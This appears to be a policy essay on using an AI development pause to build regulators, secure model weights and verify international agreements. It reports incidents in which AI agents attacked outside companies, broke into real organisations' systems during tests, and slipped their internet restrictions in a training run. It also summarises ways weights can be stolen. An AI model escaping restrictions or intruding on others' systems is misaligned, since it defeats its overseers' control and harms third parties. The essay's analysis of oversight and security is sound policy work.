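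The harder cases will take much longer. The Commission opened its case against Google's shopping service in November 2010 and fined the company in June 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in September 2024. More staff could have sped up the investigation, but probably not the appeals. An AI company that fought a case for this long could release many generations of models before the case ended. Orders to restrict or withdraw a model are therefore more useful than fines when a danger is urgent, provided that courts don't suspend them.

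### Two agencies built to a deadline

The United States has twice this century built a large regulator from scratch by a deadline set in law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in a law that President Bush signed on 19 November. The law gave the agency one year to put federal screeners at every commercial airport. The TSA hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline.

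Moving so quickly caused serious problems for the agency. The cost of its main recruitment contract rose from about $104 million to more than $700 million. It put screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and later dismissed more than a thousand of them because of what the checks found. It also had a second deadline, to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2002, which required installing large machines in airports. Congress had to give some airports another year.

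In response to the financial crisis, President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 21 July 2010, and the bureau took over its powers from other agencies exactly a year later. It hired experienced examiners from existing bank regulators and drew its money from the Federal Reserve, so it didn't need Congress to approve a budget each year. But it couldn't use its full powers over nonbank lenders until it had a director, and Senate Republicans blocked the appointment. Obama appointed one without Senate confirmation in January 2012. The bureau announced its first enforcement action that July and finished its main mortgage rules in January 2013, days before the legal deadline. The rules took effect a year later.

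So an agency with a law, money and political backing can open within a year and produce serious rules in about two and a half years. An AI regulator would resemble the bureau more than the TSA, because the TSA could train a screener in a few weeks, and it takes longer to train someone to judge whether a model is concealing what it can do. The regulator also couldn't borrow experienced examiners from an older AI regulator, since none exists, though the national testing institutes could supply some.

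A pause of two or three years could give a country that already has the necessary law enough time to turn a half-staffed office into a working regulator. Countries still debating that law, as Britain and the United States are today, could spend most of the pause on the debate.

### Faster policy or slower AI

Perhaps governments should simply move faster, as Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, three months before he called for pacing. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to having the abilities of a country of geniuses. He thought even the more willing policymakers were at least a year behind.

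He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly passengers. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. Private organisations might hire faster because they can pay more, but the government would still need a capable agency to inspect them.

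The advantage of speeding up policy over slowing down AI is that nobody has to give up or wait for the benefits of better models. A government can raise regulators' salaries in one budget and pass a law in a few months if it is frightened enough, but it can't do much to hurry an appeal court or a committee of competing companies that has to agree on a standard.

Speeding up regulators and slowing AI development also complement each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator takes 18 months to update its tests and developers release a much more capable model every six months. The tests are then three models out of date when they are ready. If the regulator works twice as fast, or development slows to half speed, they are one and a half models out of date. If both happen, the regulator finishes before the next model arrives. Amodei's June and September essays are therefore more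 compatible than they might seem, and anyone who thinks policy can only be sped up a little has a stronger reason to want slower AI development.

Amodei's essay also contains the best argument against giving regulators time too early. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws could easily have required a lot of pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had this problem with its voluntary rules. He says requirements that turn out to matter little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. On this view, regulators learn from new models, so they would learn less during a pause.

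Regulators and companies still have much to learn from the models they already have. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from their agents in May but didn't grasp what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own past tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing old records, without needing a new model, and a regulator with access to those records could have asked it to look sooner.

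The objection holds for abilities that no model has yet. Nobody can write a good test for those in advance, and a regulator that tried might well waste the pause. It would do better to spend the time on what it will need for any model: a legal right of access, staff, computing power, and practice testing existing models. The British institute had all of these except the legal right when Mythos Preview appeared, which is why it could publish its findings within a week.

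## Securing model weights and AI laboratories

The main reason to put laboratory security first among the uses of a slowdown is that nobody can recall a model once someone has copied its weights, whereas a regulator that opens a year late can still do its job. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could skip that expense and run a model for less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but RAND thinks the weights might reveal it.

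If governments paused the leading developers, anyone who stole a leading model's weights would start from the same point without being bound by the pause. The thief could remove the model's safeguards, give it more post-training and keep developing it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese ones. A theft could immediately erase the lead that a "surgical" pause depends on, since such a pause lasts about as long as the leader's head start.

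RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. One method needs only a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device. The report also defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

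| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
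| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage with no connection to outside networks, extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because frontier models are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Text answers are tiny, so in principle customers could still get them. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether the measure is extremely useful and nearly painless, or ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

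In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It warned that some of the work "may require years" but did not estimate how many. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A laboratory could therefore adopt every SL5 measure and still not know whether it was safe from such a state.

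### Where laboratories stand

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, wrote that the United States was still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. Nevo thought no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable attackers.

The companies' promises at the time were weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that would substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or dishonest employees. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have done more than they promised.

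No laboratory seems to have a public, independent rating against RAND's scale in 2026. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, but expected the practice to decline. A laboratory that allows it does not meet even RAND's SL2.

Work towards the highest security level has produced at least one concrete result. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out security requirements for AI data centres. Builders need such requirements to design a secure site, but much work remains before a working data centre meets them.

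Laboratories also have to protect what their researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways that techniques for improving AI systems can leak, some as simple as a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A company can guard its weights in one place, but its techniques are spread across documents, code and people's memories, which makes them, in RAND's words, "far harder to contain". A rival who learned them would still have to train a model, but could do so more cheaply. A company that paused could therefore lose its lead even if its weights were perfectly protected.

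### Weeks, months and years

RAND doesn't estimate how long each measure takes. A rough sorting, based on what the work involves, looks like this.

| Time needed | Measures | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Giving fewer people access to the weights, deleting stray copies, moving staff to security | Management decisions |
| Months | Hardware keys on every sensitive system, isolated networks, software that prevents copying | Installation, testing and changes to how researchers work |
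| Years | New data centres, trusted suppliers of chips and software, stricter vetting | Construction, research, manufacturing and sometimes new laws |

The quick measures can still be unpopular. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software, which takes months to build, would reduce this conflict by letting more researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

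Confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip is working on it, falls between the security measures that take months and those that take years. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step for securing weights, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. SL5 would require more hardware research, including work on special devices that hold a model's weights and let users run the model only through a narrow interface.

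The buildings are the clearest example of work limited by calendar time. Nevo wants the US government to begin with a feasibility study, then build small prototypes, and then construct full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars, with each step depending on the one before. Vetting staff could also be slow, because tougher background checks might require changes to employment law, although the nuclear industry provides a precedent.

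Nevo proposed coordinating the whole effort from the White House over two to three years. That target assumes strong political backing, and full-scale sites may well take longer. The prototypes could be useful sooner. They would run models but not train them, so a company that discovered after training that its model was dangerous could move it to one in an emergency.

RAND advises any laboratory that must climb several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures alongside the easy ones.

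### What companies did with their own pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after its agents had attacked outside companies and while it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice non-profit that also publishes on AI risk, says the purpose was to tighten security and run more safety tests. Outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Their tests covered the model's behavior, which has little bearing on whether anyone could steal it.

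OpenAI paused for a second time after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume only once it was confident in new safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the work within about two months. There doesn't seem to be a detailed public account or any outside check of the repairs it made in between.

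Anthropic also acted in August, after finding that Claude had broken into real organisations during tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks. It explained these steps in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also moved about 150 engineers, separately from its staff moves this autumn. Stopping the evaluations removed an immediate danger, but Anthropic learned less about what Claude could do to a network. No outside review of the engineers' work seems to be public.

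These three pauses were largely about containing AI agents, and RAND's levels are about preventing theft, but the two goals overlap a good deal. An isolated network hinders both agents and thieves, and an agent that misuses access its developer gave it poses much the same problem as a dishonest employee.

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. This delay was more directly about theft, because one of its two main purposes was to protect the weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He also says Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

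Anthropic has reported more finished work than OpenAI. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes highly restricted computing clusters where the company will train and run its most sensitive models. Anthropic plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its techniques, and it is replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models but kept updating its existing lines. The company also delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further and improve monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

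Anthropic says it fixed 18,000 security issues, but the total doesn't show how many were serious, how many remain, or how fast new code adds more. Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. If he is right, other laboratories probably have many such issues too, and attackers with capable models can search for the same weaknesses.

This autumn METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to measure the pace of development. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. METR didn't assess whether the new clusters would be secure against theft.

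Microsoft's experience in 2002 gives some idea of what a security pause can achieve. The company stopped work on Windows so that about 8,500 engineers could study secure programming and review their code. Microsoft planned on 30 days, but the work took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. The next server version of Windows had fewer serious flaws than its predecessor. But the engineers missed a flaw that was also in older versions, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers.

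A spy agency that had copied a model would keep quiet about it. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A laboratory could therefore end a pause believing its weights were secure when they had already been stolen. The best available check is to have skilled people try to steal them. Nevo wants American military and intelligence hackers to attack important AI systems every three months, using employees' credentials and undisclosed software flaws.

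### A fixed target for thieves

When developers release a better model every few months, a stolen one soon falls behind. During a long pause, it would remain among the best in the world. States might then make stealing such a model one of their top priorities, which would raise the security a laboratory needed from SL4 to SL5.

Thieves have the same amount of time to steal model weights with or without a pause, but without one, the model within their reach in two years would be more dangerous. A pause therefore reduces the harm a thief could do with a stolen model, though it makes theft worse for anyone who cares mainly about keeping a lead over rivals. It also helps defenders, who have fewer new systems to secure and can take unused models offline.

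The risk of theft during a pause depends heavily on when the laboratory makes security repairs. If thieves had a 2% chance of stealing the model weights each month, their chance of succeeding during a two-year pause would be about 38%. If six months of repairs at the start of the pause then cut the monthly chance to 0.5%, the total would fall to 19%, with more than half of it coming from those first six months. If the laboratory made the repairs before the pause began, the total would be 11%. These figures are only illustrative, but they support making the quick repairs before stopping development.

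Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything, and openly published models follow the leaders too. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of the American lead, based on Amodei's estimate of that lead. If Chinese developers kept going, they would catch up with a paused American company within about a year. SL5 would take longer than that, so a company or country that pauses alone can't gain enough time to reach it. An international agreement might provide the years needed, although any equipment that let rivals inspect data centres would also need securing.

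### Security without a pause

Companies could do much of this work while continuing to develop AI, as Anthropic did with its repairs this autumn. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 so that they are ready if needed, and argues that this wouldn't in itself slow AI down. The cost need not prevent the work either, since the tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres is less than Meta alone may spend on capital projects this year.

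Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company would suffer only part of the harm if someone stole its model, and if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't, it falls behind them. The second problem gets worse at higher levels of security, where strict controls make researchers less productive. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

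A law requiring the same security from every frontier developer would deal with much of the competitive problem without stopping development. It would also stay in force after a pause ended, whereas a company that tightened security only because it had stopped racing might loosen it when the race resumed.

Even with such a law, a pause would free some of the people best able to do the work. Anthropic took its first group of reassigned staff mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, and the second group includes senior technical leaders. These people already know the systems that need protecting, which a new security engineer would take time to learn. Anthropic also needs them to build its next model, so moving them probably makes some delay unavoidable.

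The cost to the company is uncertain. Amodei calls the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the postponement. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, so one day's trading is poor evidence of what investors think about security.

A pause helps with the security measures that take longest to put in place by delaying the models most worth stealing. If a secure data centre is already under construction, an extra year or two could let it open before those models exist. If nobody has chosen a site or approved a budget when the pause begins, studies and prototypes would take up most of that time.

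## Building the means to verify an agreement

A company can pause on its own without proving it to anyone, but the United States and China are unlikely to pause together unless each can verify that the other is complying. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone has begun a large training run.

Inspectors would concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas large-scale AI development needs big data centres full of hardware that governments can find, measure and withhold. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. An agreement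 would have to target large training runs, because inspectors might never notice someone training a small model on one computer.

The main methods are at very different stages of development. The costs and times below are rough judgements, except those for monitoring devices, which draw on published estimates.

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Cost | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales records exist, but no shared register | Low, mostly clerical | Months for new chips, a year or more for old ones |
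| Inspection of data centres | Possible now, with the owner's consent | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year | About a year to hire and train inspectors |
| Monitoring devices on networks | In development | Billions of dollars at first | One to two years to develop, then installation |
| Tests of declared workloads | In research | A shared data centre and its running costs | A few years |
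| Whistleblowers and intelligence | In use | Mostly within existing budgets | Immediate, though new legal protections take longer |

### Finding the chips

A register would list the owner and location of every advanced chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding identity checks on buyers and a record of each chip's movements from the factory onwards. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies design them and few factories make them, but chips already sold are harder to find.

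The best-known estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China that the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published in July. They think the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), this is possible because most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, similarly estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

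No one seems to have run a trial search to test these figures, which depend on honest records. This summer, Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee suspected of falsifying documents and indicted nine people over servers smuggled to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Smuggled chips may be a small share of the total, but a government that wanted to cheat would use those chips.

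Suppose a country has two million advanced chips and hides 1.5% of them, or 30,000. If these were as good as the chips that trained Astra, they could repeat its training in 13 to 20 months. That would only reproduce an existing model, and AI 2040 estimates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given training job halves every eight months. At that rate, a job for 100,000 chips would need only 12,500 after two years, so hidden chips matter more the longer a pause lasts.

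A register of owners also doesn't show who uses the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a White House official has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. A useful register would have to cover customers who rent computing power as well as owners.

Political obstacles may delay verification more than technical ones. According to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, American officials were considering a rule in the spring under which some exporters would monitor their chips after sale and buyers would use software that stopped them from linking the chips into larger clusters. The Commerce Department announced a tiered licensing system in March but withdrew it a little over a week later, after the AI industry objected.

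### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspectors could visit a data centre today, count its chips and compare the total with a register. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work at more than 1,300 nuclear sites and spends roughly €150 million a year on it. But inspectors could not easily tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions.

Monitoring devices could help distinguish chips that are training a model from chips that are serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas chips serving customers can work in smaller groups. A device on the cables between these groups could measure the traffic or keep it too slow for large-scale training. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect, because the model spends much of that process producing answers, as it does for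 customers. Each government would also want to take the devices apart before installation, in case the other had hidden spying equipment in them.

To test declared workloads, inspectors would need a record of what the chips had done. The data centre's operator would declare each job, and a device would store a digital fingerprint of the data passing through the network. Inspectors would then pick jobs at random, run them again and compare the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where such calculations could run without exposing private information; inspectors could check a declaration without getting a copy of the model.

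If a fraction *f* of the declarations are false and inspectors test *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false declaration is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% false, 300 tests give a 95% chance. This assumes that the devices capture all the traffic and that a repeated job gives the same result. But chips can give slightly different answers if they add the same numbers in a different order, so inspectors would have to allow small differences without leaving room for cheating.

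The AI 2040 team estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that verifying AI work in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. These estimates are compatible, since installing the equipment everywhere would take longer than developing it. Both are forecasts about technology that nobody has yet used on this scale. Alexander, who wrote a little of *Plan A*, has also recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. Fithian is more cautious and expects the tools to need some time to become "really solid". Al Ramiah and colleagues say some mechanisms aren't ready to deploy, especially those that require hardware changes.

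Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could reveal undeclared chips and buildings. A secret frontier training run would need engineers, builders and a large electricity supply, and each makes discovery more likely. Governments can use these sources now, but they can't count on a leak. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret run would risk prison. Intelligence agencies may also be unable to show their evidence without revealing how they got it, which makes it harder to persuade other countries that somebody has cheated.

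### Chips that can't train frontier models

In October, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model. Training also requires a chip to work backwards from each error to calculate how the weights should change. An inference-only chip would lack what it needs to do this efficiently, and its makers could restrict it to approved models.

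Some chips already have one model's weights built into their circuits. These chips aren't very attractive to buyers because a better model soon comes out, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group. A pause would make them a better investment because their models would stay current for longer.

The supply chain would help governments enforce a pause. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more if both the United States and China wanted it.

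The changeover would probably take several years. A new chip usually needs two to three years to go from design to mass production, although factories could expand existing designs sooner. If factories could then produce as much computing power each year as the world already had, owners could scrap their old chips after a year of full production without losing capacity, and the changeover would take three to four years. It would take eight or nine years if factories kept making ordinary chips until the new ones were ready and owners used those ordinary chips for six years.

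During those years, governments would still need to find and monitor the old chips. Inference-only chips could therefore make a long pause easier to maintain, but other verification would be needed at the start.

### OpenAI's pacing measure

Counting chips gives a poor idea of how capable a model is, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring pretraining more directly, using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text. A lower score means better predictions.

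On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross set limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

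METR staff have analyzed OpenAI's published figures but did not audit the models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate. If the recent trend continues, a limit at 0.70 would therefore start to bind quite soon.

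Perplexity has a serious gap as a measure because it leaves out progress beyond pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length, which a limit on perplexity alone would have missed. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity.

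Comparing scores between companies is also difficult. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 1,170 each, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores per token are 0.90 and 0.73. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and dividing it the same way, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies could instead measure the score per byte of text, which doesn't depend on tokens.

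Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would make it look weaker than it was. They think a simple perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other pacing proposals, and would work best as part of a larger system.

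To confirm a score, an outside tester would need access to the model itself, and might still not know whether the company had a better one. When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is much better than relying on a company's word, but a Chinese official would probably want to see the evidence.

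### Starting before verification is ready

Advocates of an international pause therefore face a circular problem, because governments need verification before they can trust a pause but may need a pause to get enough time to build the verification.

They can avoid some of this by starting now. Much of the remaining work on monitoring devices is limited by how much effort people put into it, and developers can test prototypes in ordinary data centres while AI development continues. Kokotajlo wants companies to set up divisions to do this. Design work can begin before there is an agreement, although installing the devices in a rival country would have to wait for one.

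*How to pace the US frontier* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argues that it may be better for the United States to slow its own companies through regulation first and extend the regulation abroad later. Inspectors could use American law to get into American data centres. Chinese developers would also slow down, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. But they might not slow down enough, and the United States could lose its lead before the verification equipment was ready.

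A short international pause might work with cruder checks if they exposed cheating before the cheat had gained much. If a frontier training run takes four to six months, a country that secretly began one on the first day of a six-month pause might gain one new model. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales might reveal the run before it finished. The two governments could limit the pause to the largest runs, which are the easiest to see, and extend it only if prototype verification devices had worked in a few data centres on each side.

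Six months is too short to develop the devices from scratch, so this plan works only if they are nearly ready when the pause begins. Signs of trouble would include missed dates for the first installations, inspectors waiting weeks for entry, and unexplained gaps in the chip register. A false alarm could also end the pause, so the governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate alarms.

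### Nuclear test monitoring

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In August 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships could detect most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn without building any of these posts. New American data soon suggested that far more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions than the experts had thought. Scientists also realised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

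The American government responded in September 1959 with a research programme called Vela Uniform. The programme spent roughly $250 million by the early 1970s and turned seismology from a small academic field into a large one. In 1961 the United States also began building a network of standard seismographs, which grew to about 120 stations in some 60 countries.

This work came too late for the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after a pause of almost 34 months. The moratorium also held back some of the research, because seismologists needed nuclear explosions to study. They tested the cavity idea with conventional explosives in a Louisiana salt mine, but Vela Uniform didn't conduct its first nuclear test until October 1963.

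By then, governments had partly avoided the problem. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect largely from outside the other's territory, but allowed underground tests. An early AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest training runs and leave smaller ones until verification tools improved. Exempting what was hard to verify had a drawback, however, because the nuclear powers went on to conduct well over a thousand underground tests.

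A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996, after more than two years of negotiation. It still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. But a preparatory organisation began building the monitoring network anyway, with 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned. The network was little more than half complete when North Korea conducted its first test in October 2006, yet more than 20 stations detected the explosion. By 2025, over 300 of the 337 facilities were operating to the required standard. Construction cost about $1 billion, and the organisation's budget is around $130 million a year.

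The network shows that governments can spend decades funding and building a verification system without a binding treaty. But inspectors can't visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force. AI verification would run into this limit sooner, because a device that monitors AI chips has to be inside the other country's data centre, whereas a seismic station can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

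## Negotiating international agreements and institutions

An agreement between states to allow monitoring devices in each other's data centres would probably take years, as most arms treaties do, and go through four stages. States would first have to move from a serious proposal to formal talks, and then from talks to a signed text. Enough of them would then have to ratify the text, or formally accept it as binding, for it to enter into force. Finally, somebody would have to build the institution that carries it out.

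The table covers nine agreements on weapons or nuclear technology and one on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The number after each date shows how many years had passed since the previous stage.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Formal talks | Signature | Entry into force | Institution at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Dec 1953 | Feb 1956 (2.2) | Oct 1956 (0.7) | Jul 1957 (0.8) | 1962 (about 5) |
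| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | Oct 1958 (4.6) | Aug 1963 (4.8) | Oct 1963 (0.2) | None planned |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 (6.8) | Jul 1968 (2.9) | Mar 1970 (1.7) | Feb 1972 (1.9) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 (0.9) | Apr 1972 (2.8) | Mar 1975 (3.0) | None planned |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1972 | Mar 1980 (8.0) | Jan 1993 (12.8) | Apr 1997 (4.3) | Jun 1997 (0.1) |
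| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Dec 1979 | Nov 1981 (2.0) | Dec 1987 (6.0) | Jun 1988 (0.5) | Jul 1988 (0.1) |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Apr 1983 | Dec 1986 (3.6) | Sep 1987 (0.8) | Jan 1989 (1.3) | Jan 1991 (2.0) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | Jan 1994 (39.8) | Sep 1996 (2.7) | Not yet (over 30) | Preparatory body only |
| Iran nuclear deal | Jun 2006 | Oct 2013 (7.4) | Jul 2015 (1.7) | Oct 2015 (0.3) | Jan 2016 (0.2) |
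| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | Apr 2009 | May 2009 (0.1) | Apr 2010 (0.9) | Feb 2011 (0.8) | Apr 2011 (0.2) |
| **Median, in years** | | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| **Range, in years** | | 0.1 to 39.8 | 0.7 to 12.8 | 0.2 to over 30 | 0.1 to about 5 |

Signatures and entries into force are matters of record, but the earlier dates involve some judgement. The table counts both test bans from Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru's call for a halt to nuclear tests, and the IAEA from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Counting the IAEA from the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology would make its first stage nearly ten years long. Nobody signed the Iran deal, so the table uses the dates when the negotiators announced it and formally adopted it. The last column mostly shows when inspections could begin. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty it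 shows when the first inspection agreement took effect, and for the Montreal Protocol it shows when a fund to help poorer countries comply began work.

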